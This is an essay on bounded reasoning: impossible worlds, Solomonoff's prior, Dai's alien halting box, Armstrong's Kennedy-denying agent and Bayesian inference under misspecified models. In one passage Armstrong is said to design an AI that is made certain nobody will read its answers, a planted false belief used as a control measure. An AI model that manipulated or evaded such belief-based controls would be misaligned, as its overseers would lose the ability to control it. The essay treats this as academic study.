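In 1975 Jaakko Hintikka proposed adding impossible worlds to the model. An impossible world represents a contradictory state of affairs that a limited reasoner has not yet ruled out. In the simplest version, any set of sentences counts as a world, and a sentence is true at a world if it belongs to the set. An agent's credence in a sentence is the total probability of the worlds that contain it. She can then be certain of the axioms of arithmetic but unsure of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Even if the axioms entail the conjecture, some of her worlds contain the axioms but not the conjecture. Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella compared this approach with three others in 2011. They found that in some settings all four can describe the same states of knowledge, but that they can differ in which states they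 can describe once probabilities are involved.

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, applies the idea to choice. An agent can take either $100 or a box that is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 has one particular value and holds $200 otherwise. If the box does hold $200, it holds $200 in every consistent world, so the standard theory can't distinguish it from a certain $200. To explain why anyone would hesitate, we need an inconsistent world where the box is empty.

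Lipman gives several reasons not to add every contradictory world. An agent who could bet on any of the first 10,000 digits would need at least 100,000 states, although only one is truly possible. She would then have to compare a far larger set of acts, a strange requirement for someone with limited powers. Some of the worlds would be very peculiar, such as one where 200 times 1 is not 200. Under the standard theory, she would also need sensible preferences given any evidence, including the news that envelope A holds $10 more than B, B holds $10 more than C, and C holds $10 more than A.

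He therefore derives the impossible worlds from the agent's choices. If she takes the $100, she must think the box might be empty, so he adds a world where it is. This is a good way to describe which worlds someone has kept, but it doesn't help the clerk decide which ones to keep, because he can add worlds to match almost any pattern of choice.

In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring proves that we cannot keep worlds with subtle contradictions and reject those with blatant ones if worlds are complete, meaning that each world settles, for every sentence, whether that sentence or its negation is true. He calls a set of sentences blatantly inconsistent if at most one step of logic produces a sentence and its negation. Deciding which worlds to keep in this way would be natural, because competent people overlook subtle contradictions but nobody takes seriously a world where it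 is raining and not raining.

The proof uses a standard result about consistency. A set of sentences is consistent if it meets two conditions:

- For every sentence A, it contains either A or "not A", and not both.
- It contains "if A then B" exactly when it lacks A or contains B.

A complete but contradictory world must therefore break one of these conditions. It may contain both A and "not A". If it does not, it contains A, "if A then B" and "not B", or it contains the negation of "if A then B" along with either "not A" or B. One step of reasoning is enough to reveal any of these contradictions.

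Suppose the premises of a long proof are true in some world but its conclusion is false. Then some line of the proof must be false in that world even though every line it depends on is true. Each line follows by a simple step, so the contradiction is blatant. If the clerk rejects every world with a blatant contradiction, only consistent worlds remain and she is logically omniscient again. If she keeps such worlds, nothing in her set of worlds reflects her ability to reason.

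Bjerring's result covers only propositional logic and complete worlds. He leaves open whether worlds with gaps, where some sentences are neither true nor false, would do better. They might not help much, since a competent person would presumably also reject a world that contained "A and B" but left A unsettled.

The more doubtful assumption is that a competent person rejects any world with a blatant contradiction anywhere in it. The contradiction in the clerk's world may be one line among billions. She would recognise it immediately if shown it, but she could search for a lifetime without finding it. Her competence seems to consist in what she can do with the sentences in front of her, which a list of the worlds she has ruled out doesn't capture.

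### A few steps at a time

Skipper and Bjerring accept that any set of sentences, however contradictory, may count as a world. They represent an agent's competence by the number of inference steps the agent can perform. Someone who starts from "(A and B) and (A and B)" needs one step to reach "A and B" and another to reach A, so an agent limited to one step can't reach A.

In their model, reasoning adds sentences to worlds. A world that contains "if A then B" and "not B" can gain "not A" in one step. The world's probability stays the same, so the agent's credence in "not A" goes up. They prove that if B follows from A within n steps, some line of reasoning of that length will leave her credence in B at least as high as her credence in A was. She can become certain of a tautology in the same way if it has a short enough proof. She avoids omniscience because short inferences can add up to one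 that is too long for her, so she may be able to get from A to B, and from B to C, but not from A to C.

Conditional credence needs a new definition for these agents. The usual one divides the credence in "A and B" by the credence in B, but a world may contain A and B separately without containing the sentence "A and B", so that ratio no longer makes sense. Skipper and Bjerring instead divide the total probability of the worlds that contain both A and B by that of the worlds that contain B, and they show that Bayes' theorem still holds.

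A larger drawback is that reasoning never rules out a world in this model. When the clerk's reasoning exposes a contradiction in a world, that world keeps its probability, even though she should then drop it. A natural addition would be a rule that removes such worlds and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

Francesco Berto and Mark Jago object that the model covers what an agent can infer but not what she should infer. Skipper and Bjerring reply that someone who made every inference she could would fill her mind with trivialities, and that settling which inferences she should make is no more a task for formal epistemology than settling which evidence she should gather. That seems to give formal epistemology too small a role, since she needs some of these inferences to work out whether she should use the lift. Pettigrew regards the two projects as complementary, and his method of weighing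 an inference's drawbacks against its benefits can be used to work out when it is worth making.

### Information she has but cannot use

Someone who knows how to spell "dreamt" may still fail to complete a crossword entry that ends in MT, yet if a friend asks her whether "dreamt" ends in MT, she says yes at once. Elga and Rayo conclude that a single set of credences can't describe her. They instead use a table that gives a coherent set of credences for each kind of situation she may be in, and they say she should maximise expected utility using the credences for her current situation. Philosophers call a state of mind like this fragmented, an idea that goes back to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker.

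Fragmentation lets Elga and Rayo require an agent to be logically competent without requiring her to be logically omniscient. If she has a single set of credences, and her credence never drops from the premise of an obvious inference to its conclusion, then it can't drop over a chain of a thousand such inferences, even if the final conclusion isn't obvious. Elga and Rayo require only that an obvious logical fact be available to the agent when she is attending to the sentences it concerns. For example, when she is thinking about both "it is sunny and windy" and "it is sunny", she must see that the first entails the second. She needn't have all such facts available at once.

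In another of their examples, someone offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence amounts to saying that it is sunny, that it is windy, and that it is not both, but its structure hides this. If Watson's credence in it is 0.1, the bet looks worth £10. He then considers the parts of the sentence one at a time, conditioning on how "and", "or" or "not" works in each, until his credence reaches zero. At each point, he has the option of thinking about a further part, and the theory evaluates this option by its expected utility, like any other. Elga and Rayo admit that this threatens a regress, since deciding what to think about also takes thought.

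They need no impossible worlds, because the words in Watson's sentence could have had different meanings. He is unsure which consistent worlds make the sentence true. This explanation works less well for the clerk, who seems to be unsure about the number, not about the word "prime". In reply to a similar objection about mathematics, they say that a person's beliefs are features of her whole table and need not match high credence in any one row.

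Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, agrees that the failure is often a failure to access information the agent already has. A poor chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. If somebody explains the sequence to him, every move in it is one he already knew the piece could make. Schwarz also describes showing his ten-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. A two-digit number with digits a and b equals 10a + b, which is 9a + (a + b), and 9a is always divisible by 3. She already knew every step but had not put them together.

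Schwarz thinks it is a mistake to describe such cases using impossible worlds. If the chess player gave credence to a world where his move was safe, it is hard to say what that world was like. Perhaps the bishop couldn't move there, or its move was no threat, but neither seems to be what the player had in mind. Schwarz finds fragmentation more promising but still too crude, because people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. He suspects there may be no simple general account of how people retrieve what they know.

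The diagnosis fits the chess player better than the clerk. He could have found the checkmate with a minute's thought, but she could spend longer than the age of the universe trying possible factors of a two-hundred-digit number. Even if her problem is one of access, she has to decide what to do with the crate before she solves it. She needs a credence to make that decision, such as 0.008, and she can't get one from a theory of how she stores information.

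### Excluding worlds as proofs arrive

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner whose credences in mathematical claims improve as proofs come in. They picture a market where a share in each claim pays $1 if the claim is true, and the share's price on a given day is the reasoner's credence in the claim. A theorem-prover publishes new proofs every day, and traders, which are reasonably fast computer programs, try to profit from mistakes in the prices.

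Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by the value of its holdings in every world that the proofs published so far have not refuted. These worlds must respect the meanings of "and", "or" and "not", but they may contain contradictions that nobody has yet exposed. A trader exploits the market if its losses stay within some limit in all of these worlds while its possible winnings grow without bound. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no fast trader can exploit, and the paper gives an algorithm for one.

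Exclusion is gradual on this account, because each proof removes some of the worlds used to judge the reasoner. In the long run, the reasoner's credences satisfy the axioms of probability, approach 1 for provable claims, and stay above zero for any claim that can't be disproved. Its credences can also be sensible before it has proofs. For example, if no fast program can calculate certain remote digits of pi in time or find a pattern in them, the reasoner's credence that a given one of those digits is a 7 will settle near one in ten. The clerk made the same kind of judgement when she relied on how often large numbers are prime.

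However, these results concern what happens eventually. A logical inductor may be badly wrong about any particular crate, and the published algorithm is far too slow to use. The theory also assumes that the theorem-prover never makes a mistake, so it does not cover how to handle addition errors.

### Is impossibility something one learns?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that people should initially include impossible worlds among their possibilities and treat learning that a world is impossible like any other discovery. In a discussion on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he wrote that if someone knows a world to be impossible, "one should consider that to be information, not a prior" (a credence held before the evidence). He was answering a reader who said that it is never irrational to include only consistent worlds. Hanson replied that it does seem irrational for someone who realises she can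 make errors in logic.

The crate illustrates his point. Suppose the clerk adds up the digits and gets a multiple of 3. If she treats this as conclusive, she excludes the worlds where the number is prime and uses the lift. If she treats it as evidence, she should allow for the chance that she added wrongly. Suppose that when a number isn't a multiple of 3, she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a slip that suggests it is. Her credence that the number is prime is then about 0.000016, and the lift is worth about 8.4, slightly more than carrying. If she makes such slips twice as often, the lift is worth only about 6.7, and she should carry the crate. The right choice therefore depends on her reliability, which she can't take into account once she has excluded the worlds where she is wrong.

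One reader objected that a contradictory world must make every sentence both true and false, so no evidence could distinguish between such worlds. Hanson answered that impossible worlds need not include every sentence. Hintikka's proposal supports him, because a set of sentences can contain one contradiction and be otherwise ordinary. Another reader thought it would be unreasonable to expect people who consider such worlds to share a prior. This second objection matters because Hanson was defending the view that rational people with a common prior should not knowingly disagree. He held, as an ideal standard, that everyone should consider the same worlds.

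It is harder to explain where the prior comes from. Many computer scientists are confident that P is not equal to NP, though nobody has proved it. The claim means, roughly, that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. A reader asked what could justify a high prior in this claim, and Hanson replied only that we can't avoid having priors. The clerk can use the frequency of primes to set a prior for the crate, but there is no obvious class of similar conjectures to count for P and NP. Hanson's claim is convincing as advice about how to treat one's own proofs, but it leaves open how much credence to give a world before trying to refute it.

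It also implies that people should hardly ever exclude a world completely. When a reader raised this, Hanson agreed, saying he didn't see how we could ever rule out any ordinary claim when our reasoning is so error-prone. He would in effect extend regularity to contradictions, so an agent would have to consider even more worlds than regularity's usual defenders require.

### Recovering an agent's worlds from her choices

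In *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026) show how to infer from someone's bets which worlds she considers, including contradictory ones. Suppose a bet pays if at least one sentence on a list is true. If adding sentence A to a list that contains sentence B never makes the bet more attractive to her, whatever else is on the list, then she takes A to imply B. They prove that if her preferences between bets are transitive, some set of worlds matches all the implications she perceives. More than one set may match them, but under fairly weak conditions there is a largest and a smallest.

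They apply this to an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. Eighty-five per cent of them ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". Someone who ranks the sentences this way would presumably pay more for a bet that wins if either sentence is true than for a bet that wins only if "Linda is a bank teller" is true. If so, that person's worlds include one where Linda is a feminist bank teller but not a bank teller.

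Bets can also distinguish between explanations of the mistake. Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case they would see a benefit in adding "bank teller" to a bet on the longer sentence. Others may have read "and" as "or". They would see no benefit in the addition, because on their reading being a bank teller was already enough to make the longer sentence true.

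Suppose a participant who took "bank teller" to exclude feminists now realises that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin represent this without removing any worlds. The participant now takes "Linda is a bank teller" to be true in a world where she previously took it to be false. On this account, an agent can correct a logical error by changing her mind about what is true in a world, while for Pettigrew she corrects it by excluding the world.

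The other main example adapts an experiment published by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa in 2014. The true colour is red or blue with equal probability. A participant sees a signal that is right two times in three, then votes for a colour, as do two computers. If the true colour is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes blue with probability 2/3 and red otherwise. The participant wins $20 if the majority is right.

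She should always vote blue, even if her signal is red. Her vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the colour is blue. If the computers vote independently, voting blue after a red signal wins about 96 per cent of the time, while voting red wins about 81 per cent. Yet Piermont and Zuazo-Garin report that 80 per cent of participants were still not voting strategically after 40 rounds.

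They suggest that such a participant understands the rules but treats "my vote decides the outcome" as independent of how the computers vote. The worlds she considers then include some where both computers vote red and her vote is still decisive, which is impossible under the rules. If someone tells her that the computers disagreed, she can drop the worlds where they both voted red. In the remaining worlds the colour is blue, so she no longer needs to work out what a decisive vote implies. This fits several other experiments, which found that people reason better about contingencies when there is less uncertainty.

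## Whether an agent that has excluded the true world can still learn

Any of these agents may exclude the world she actually lives in. If the clerk gives zero credence to there being explosives, no number of alarms will convince her that there are any, but she might still learn to expect the next alarm. Two thought experiments, one about an alien machine and one about President Kennedy, suggest that an agent can often learn to predict well without believing the truth. Whether good predictions are enough depends on what she has to decide.

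### A prior over every program

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior, or set of starting credences, for an agent who knows nothing about the world. Her observations form a string of 0s and 1s, and her hypotheses are computer programs that generate such strings. A program n bits long gets a weight of 1/2ⁿ, which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. To keep the total from exceeding 1, no program may be the beginning of another. If the only programs were 0, 10 and 110, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, or 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 after rescaling to make them sum to 1. Shorter programs get more credence, so Solomonoff's prior is a formal version of Occam's razor.

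The prior gives every program some credence, but it covers only computable worlds, meaning those whose history, or the probabilities behind it, a program could calculate. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve certain well-defined problems, such as deciding, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever (the halting problem). If a program H could always decide this, someone could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite, running forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

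A machine that solved the halting problem would be very useful. For example, it could settle Goldbach's conjecture. One could write a program that checks the even numbers above 2 in turn and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. The conjecture is true if and only if this program never stops, which the machine could determine.

### The aliens' box

In *is induction unformalizable?*, Dai (2005) imagines that aliens give Earth a free sample of a black box that they claim solves the halting problem, and offer to sell more. Nobody may look inside, but scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. An AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud still forbids anyone to buy a box. The AI uses a form of Solomonoff's prior, so it has zero credence that such a box can exist. It attributes the sample's record to chance, and would do so however many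 more right answers the box gave. Most of us would come to believe the aliens, so Dai concludes that the prior fails to capture what we mean by learning from experience.

A prior based on a more powerful kind of computer does not solve the problem. If its programs could consult a halting box, the prior would assign some credence to the aliens' claim, but none to a machine that solved the halting problem for those programs. Dai had earlier proposed weighting objects by the length of their descriptions in set theory, which covers all these machines. But a device that decides the truth of every statement in set theory has no finite description in set theory, so this prior assigns it zero credence.

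Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, argues against any prior P that is supposed to favour things with short descriptions. The argument concerns the smallest integer to which P gives a credence below some extremely small number. That phrase is itself a short description of the integer, so P should have given the integer more credence. One reader objected that this description doesn't raise the integer's credence under Solomonoff's prior, because nobody can use it to calculate the integer. Dai replied that we can't be sure that physics is computable, and that if it isn't, someone might build a device that finds the integer.

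### Zero credence, or no hypothesis at all

In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai (2012) restated the puzzle with a device that decides the truth of any statement in a second-order logic, where statements can be about all sets or properties of things as well as the things themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, replied that the agent shouldn't assign the device zero credence. Instead, he wrote, "it should actually be inconceivable to the agent". He thought that an agent who can finitely describe a thing and a property should never have zero credence that the thing has the property.

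Yudkowsky based his reply on Alfred Tarski's theorem that no consistent language that can express arithmetic can also define truth for its own sentences. With such a definition, the language would contain a sentence that amounts to "this sentence is not true". Yudkowsky understood the device to answer every question about the universe, including questions about itself. If someone asks it, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", then "yes" is wrong because the device didn't answer "no", and "no" is wrong because it did, so no consistent world contains a device that always answers such questions correctly.

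Dai answered that his device reports on a logic, not on the universe. If the device exists, a full description of the universe needs a stronger language than that logic, so the device reports on something simpler than the universe it is in. This is not contradictory, and an agent ought to be able to conceive of it.

Yudkowsky then suggested a substitute that the logic could describe, a device that reports which sentences hold in every set of some background set theory. Dai found that the two devices would disagree about the claim that the theory's axioms lead to a contradiction. He assumed that the axioms are consistent, so his own device would print "false". But he also assumed that no set is large enough to make all the axioms true. Within every set, it then holds trivially that if the axioms are true, anything follows, so Yudkowsky's device would print "true". Yudkowsky doubted the assumption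 about sets, and they did not settle the matter. Yudkowsky also pointed out that no collection of languages contains the definition of truth for all of its languages together. Dai agreed that the difficulty affects more than Solomonoff's prior, but he still wanted either a prior that gives every such device some credence or a principled reason for giving it none.

Yudkowsky's argument works for a device that answers every question about a world that includes the device, but not for the original halting box, which only classifies ordinary programs. Those programs can't consult the box, so the box never has to answer a question about its own answers, and a consistent world could contain it.

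Making the box inconceivable to the agent wouldn't help her learn either, because conditioning can't add a missing hypothesis or raise a credence of zero. With Solomonoff's prior, she has both problems. She considers the endless sequence of correct answers but gives it zero credence. None of her programs matches the explanation that the box solves the halting problem, so that explanation isn't among her hypotheses.

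### Why her predictions come right anyway

Another contributor to the 2012 discussion argued that the agent can learn to use the box without believing in it. Suppose people ask the aliens about some programs and then run them. A good strategy is to expect that the programs the aliens classify as running forever will never stop, give the others a small chance of stopping at each step, and keep a fallback in case the aliens are frauds. A computer could follow this strategy, so it is already one of the hypotheses in Solomonoff's prior. Yudkowsky had made the same point more generally in a 2009 reply to Dai. He saw the prior as an attempt to do as well as any computable method of prediction, including the methods of people who think the universe is uncomputable, and not as an assumption that the universe is computable.

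The proof is short. Let M(x) be the credence that the agent's prior gives to a string of observations x, and let Q(x) be the credence that some computable strategy gives it. M is a weighted sum of all such strategies, and Q has some positive weight w in it. The other terms in the sum can't be negative, so

M(x) ≥ w × Q(x).

Taking logarithms and changing signs gives

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ Q(x) + log₂(1/w).

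Each side measures a total loss under a scoring rule by which a predictor loses −log₂ p bits whenever something happens to which she had given credence p. She loses nothing if p was 1, one bit if it was 1/2, and about 6.6 bits if it was 0.01. The inequality means that her total loss can never exceed Q's by more than log₂(1/w) bits, however long the string is and whatever produced it.

Suppose the agent records each test of the box as a pass or a fail. Let Q be a strategy that gives credence 3/4 to the first pass, 8/9 to the second, 15/16 to the third, and so on. The product of all these credences is 1/2, so if the box never fails, Q's total loss is one bit. If the program for Q is 1,000 bits long, Q's weight is 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰, and the agent's total loss is at most 1,001 bits, even over infinitely many tests. She loses at least one bit each time she gives a pass a credence of 1/2 or less, so she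 can do this at most 1,001 times. Because her total loss is finite, her loss on each test must shrink towards zero, so her credence in the next pass approaches 1. The AI in Dai's story would therefore come to rely on the box if it used the prior properly.

The example is easier than the real case because "pass, pass, pass" is a computable string. A full record would include the box's answers, which no program could generate. The inequality then limits the agent's loss on the whole record but doesn't guarantee that she predicts the tests well. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that an agent can learn a computable pattern inside an otherwise patternless record if she rescales her prior so that her credences for the next bit always add up to 1. Without the rescaling, she can miss even simple patterns.

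The agent has better guarantees when the world is computable. According to *Two Questions about Solomonoff Induction*, if a computable probability distribution generates the observations, the agent's predictions quickly converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, though they may fail to converge on some exceptional sequences. In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, Hutter (2003) asked whether they converge on every sequence that is random by Per Martin-Löf's strict definition. He and Andrej Muchnik later found that for some versions of the prior, they don't converge on all of these sequences.

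### Trusting the box without believing in it

The agent now expects the box to pass its next test, but she still has zero credence that it is right about every program. She explains its success in other ways, for instance that it contains an enormous table of answers or searches for proofs up to some very great length. Nobody could complete a test that distinguished a box with a high enough limit from a real solution to the halting problem. One might therefore doubt that people who believe the aliens have any evidence she lacks.

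They could reply that their explanation is simpler. Each time the box gets a harder program right, it rules out some of the limits she had in mind, and she moves to a higher one without ever considering that there may be no limit. But hard tests are difficult to find. A later comment on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* describes how researchers classify very small programs by whether they halt. Most are easy to classify, but the researchers have already found machines with only six internal states whose behaviour depends on unsolved problems in mathematics. If the box classified one of these as running forever, nobody could currently check the answer.

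Some defenders of Solomonoff's prior think it doesn't matter that the agent lacks this belief. They regard the programs as methods of reasoning, not as possible worlds, so on their view she has excluded only methods that no computer could carry out, and people presumably can't use those either. This is a good reply if she only wants to predict her observations. But a person can suppose that the world is uncomputable and ask what else would follow, such as whether the box contains an unknown physical process that we could put to other uses. A program can predict the box's test results without containing anything that corresponds to that thought. An agent who cares about the world itself as well as her observations needs hypotheses about what is in it.

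Good predictions don't always lead to good decisions either. *Does Solomonoff always win?*, a post by a writer known as cousin_it, compares three games in which a person and a Solomonoff agent predict a sequence of bits:

- In the first, they state credences and lose points by the logarithmic rule. The person can never get ahead by more than a constant.
- In the second, they bet part of their money on each bit at even odds. The person can never have more than a fixed multiple of the agent's money.
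- In the third, they have to call out 0 or 1, and they win or lose a dollar each time. Here the person can beat the agent by an unlimited amount.

Suppose each bit is the opposite of what the agent calls, so she loses a dollar every round. Someone who always calls 0 wins exactly when someone who always calls 1 loses, so at any point at least one of them has not lost money overall. Yet the agent's credences approach 1/2, which is nearly right. She loses because she has to bet a full dollar on one bit even when she thinks it only negligibly more likely than the other.

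Dai had described a similar game in 2009, and Yudkowsky objected that it requires an opponent who knows exactly how the agent will reason. Any predictor who doesn't randomise would lose to such an opponent. Dai then looked for a more natural example and based one on the busy beaver numbers. BB(n) is, roughly, the longest that a program of size n can run and still stop. These numbers eventually outgrow any sequence that a program can calculate. The sequence in his game consists of runs of 1s whose lengths are BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on, with a 0 after each run. A bet on 1 always pays 1/2¹⁰⁰, and a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise.

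After the first few runs, a person who knows what the sequence is should always bet on 1, because she can't guess where a run will end and will win far more by betting on 1 throughout. The Solomonoff agent gives some credence to the run's ending at any point that is easy to describe, such as twice the length of the last run or the square of that length. Whenever that credence is above 1/2¹⁰⁰, the agent bets on 0. These bets are nearly always wrong, and each run has more such points than the last, so the agent falls further behind the person who always bets on 1.

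The person does better by reasoning about a quantity she can't calculate. She can prove that one policy is better than another even though she can't calculate the value of either. The stakes are very small, and few real sequences are like this one, but the example does not depend on an opponent.

People are still discussing Dai's questions. A technical introduction to Solomonoff's theory cited his 2012 list of open problems in November 2025, and a comment on the post *Probabilities are not the right concept* cited it in May 2026.

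### The agent who can't believe that Kennedy was assassinated

The halting box is an unusual case because it involves infinitely many claims. Stuart Armstrong, who studies ways to control AI systems, describes an agent who excludes a single ordinary fact. She has zero credence that anyone assassinated John F. Kennedy.

If she had been in charge of Kennedy's security in Dallas, she would have sent his guards home. Just after the shooting, she thinks the films are fakes, the witnesses are deluded, and the body belongs to a double or an actor. She suspects a huge conspiracy and expects someone to confess or decisive evidence to turn up.

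When the agent finds no evidence of a conspiracy, she concludes that the conspirators are extremely thorough, and so begins to expect that new evidence will also point to an assassination. If she keeps investigating, even a perfect conspiracy will come to seem less likely than a miracle. Perhaps Lee Harvey Oswald shot at the president and missed, and the president's head exploded at the same moment from natural causes. This might lead her to expect other miracles, but she looks for them and finds none. She settles on a single, unrepeatable miracle that left no physical trace, and from then on she expects almost exactly what everyone else expects.

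She moves from conspiracy to miracle by ordinary conditioning, while her credence in the assassination stays at zero. Suppose she starts out thinking that a conspiracy is a billion times as likely as a miracle, and that each investigation has an even chance of exposing a conspiracy if there is one. Every investigation that finds nothing halves the odds of conspiracy over miracle. After thirty of them the two explanations are about equally likely, and after forty the miracle is about a thousand times more likely.

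Her predictions recover because she has not excluded every world with the right future. Some worlds where nobody assassinated Kennedy have the same archival evidence and later history as worlds where somebody did. Armstrong notes that this requires a world complex and random enough for different pasts to lead to the same future. He wanted to design an AI that would be certain nobody was going to read its answers, so he needed the reverse, a false belief that changes what the AI expects in future without distorting its view of the past.

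The clerk can also find a substitute for the worlds she excludes, but hers is more dangerous. Suppose she has zero credence in explosives and a credence of 0.001 that the detector is stuck and will always sound. After two alarms, her credence that it is stuck rises to about 0.91, and after ten she is practically certain. She now predicts alarms about as well as someone who believes the crate contains explosives. But she sends the crate up in the lift, because she blames the alarms on the detector and still thinks the crate is safe.

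Kennedy's death is in the past, and once the agent has settled on a miracle, almost nothing she will ever see or do depends on how he died. But the contents of the crate still matter. The clerk's substitute matches the truth about the detector but not about the lift, and the clerk will have no evidence about the lift until she uses it. The Kennedy agent was in the same position when she sent the guards home.

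### When the closest hypothesis is good enough

Statisticians have studied the general problem because their models rarely include the exact truth. Robert Berk proved the best-known result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Suppose the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, which the agent has excluded. Under technical conditions, her credence concentrates on those of her hypotheses closest to that distribution. Distance here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra loss per observation, under the logarithmic scoring rule, from predicting with the hypothesis instead of the true distribution.

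The closest hypothesis may still predict badly. Suppose the clerk starts with her usual credences about the crate and the detector. In fact the crate is safe, but passing lorries set the detector off in 60 per cent of her tests. Each alarm multiplies the odds on explosives by 99, and each silence divides them by 99. Ten typical tests, with six alarms and four silences, therefore multiply the odds by 99², or about 10,000. She soon becomes almost certain that the crate holds explosives, because the true alarm rate of 60 per cent is closer to the 99 per cent she expects from explosives than to the 1 per cent she expects from a safe crate. Her average loss is about 2.7 bits a test, whereas someone who gave an alarm a 50 per cent chance each time would lose only one bit.

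If lorries set off the detector exactly half the time, her two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, and her credence never stops swinging between near certainty that the crate is safe and near certainty that it isn't.

Berk's conditions can also fail. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2017), Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen simulated an agent who fits curves to data. All her hypotheses assume that the data points scatter equally widely all along the curve. In fact, about half the points lie exactly on the curve, and the rest scatter around it. The best curve is among her hypotheses, but as the data accumulate, she gives more and more credence to curves that are needlessly complicated and predict badly. This happens because a mixture of many bad curves can match the uneven scatter better than any single curve, and so gets a better logarithmic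 score.

This can continue indefinitely if she always has more complicated curves to turn to. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend that she learn more slowly. Before updating, she takes the probability of the data under each hypothesis and raises it to a power below 1. She can choose the power that would have worked best on the data so far. In their simulations this largely removes the problem, though it means giving up Bayes' rule in its usual form.

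These results are about agents who only observe. An agent who acts also affects what evidence she gets, so she may fail to learn even if she has not excluded the true world. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) for AIXI, an idealised agent that uses a version of Solomonoff's prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy, there is a version of the prior on which AIXI follows that policy for as long as the policy's expected reward stays above some minimum. This version gives high credence to a world in which any departure from the policy means no reward ever again. AIXI therefore never departs from the policy, and so never finds out that it is not in that world.

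The prior in their proof still gives every computable world some credence, including the true one. So regularity does not ensure that an agent will seek evidence, though its defenders recommend it because it lets her learn from whatever evidence she gets. For example, a clerk who suspects that the lift is rigged and carries every crate by hand will never learn that the lift is safe.

### Checking the model from outside

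Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that good statisticians deal with truths their model excludes by testing and revising the model, not by conditioning. They condition within a model that they know is false in some respects, then test the model as a whole. One way is to simulate new data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. If the two differ in a way that matters, the statistician changes the model.

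The clerk with the lorries could have used this method. After a hundred tests with sixty alarms, she is certain that the crate holds explosives and that the detector therefore sounds 99 per cent of the time. If she simulates a hundred tests on those assumptions, she will get about 99 alarms and almost never fewer than 90. Her real result of sixty shows that something is wrong. Her credences don't reveal this, because they are divided only between explosives and no explosives. The check would also help the clerk with zero credence in explosives who hears ten alarms. If she assumes a working detector, her simulations will usually contain no alarms.

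The clerk doesn't need an alternative model to see that she should look for one. A strict Bayesian might object that unlikely things happen under every model, so it makes no sense to reject one without a better alternative, but she can look for an alternative without rejecting her current model. A more serious limitation is that she has to choose which features of the data to compare. If she had already attributed the alarms to a stuck detector, checking the number of alarms would reveal no problem. Similarly, the Kennedy agent would pass almost every check once she had settled on her miracle. Even when a check reveals a problem, it doesn't supply the missing hypothesis or determine how much credence to give it.

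Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, instead changes what counts as a hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to every possible observation, and so describes the whole world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is, roughly, a set of probability distributions, which can specify some matters and leave others open. For example, the hypothesis that tests will always agree with the aliens' box contains every distribution on which they do, whatever answers the box gives. The agent can therefore learn this regularity without a theory of where the answers come from. She chooses the policy whose expected utility is highest under the distribution in the set that is worst for that policy. To keep her later choices in line with her original plan, the update rule keeps track of the expected utility of the possibilities that her evidence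 has ruled out. One of the sets still has to contain the true world, but no hypothesis has to match it exactly. A very broad set may contain such bad cases that she becomes far too cautious.

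## Whether the choices of an excluding agent fit together

A clerk who gives explosives zero credence can learn to predict every alarm and still send the crate up in the lift. That is a bad choice, but it follows from her beliefs, so it doesn't show that she is incoherent. To find out whether exclusion makes her incoherent, we have to compare her choices with one another. Under the simplest rule for excluding worlds, she ignores every event whose probability is at or below a fixed threshold.

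### Tiny probabilities and huge stakes

Philosophers proposed such thresholds because expected utility can give great weight to events that hardly anyone takes seriously. Martin Smith, in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines a stranger who demands his wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war if he refuses. Suppose the threat has a one-in-a-billion chance of being genuine, and the war would kill several billion people. Keeping the wallet then leads to several deaths in expectation, so someone who maximises expected utility should hand it over. Finding the stranger less credible doesn't help, because he can always threaten something worse. *Tiny probabilities of great value* uses the term "fanaticism" for the general idea that, for any chance above zero, some finite prize is big enough to make that chance better than a given certain good.

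The idea of ignoring small probabilities is much older than this example. Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it for a game in which a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2ⁿ if that takes n tosses. Each possible n adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay much to play. A player who ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000 leaves out every outcome that takes ten or more tosses and values the game at about $9.

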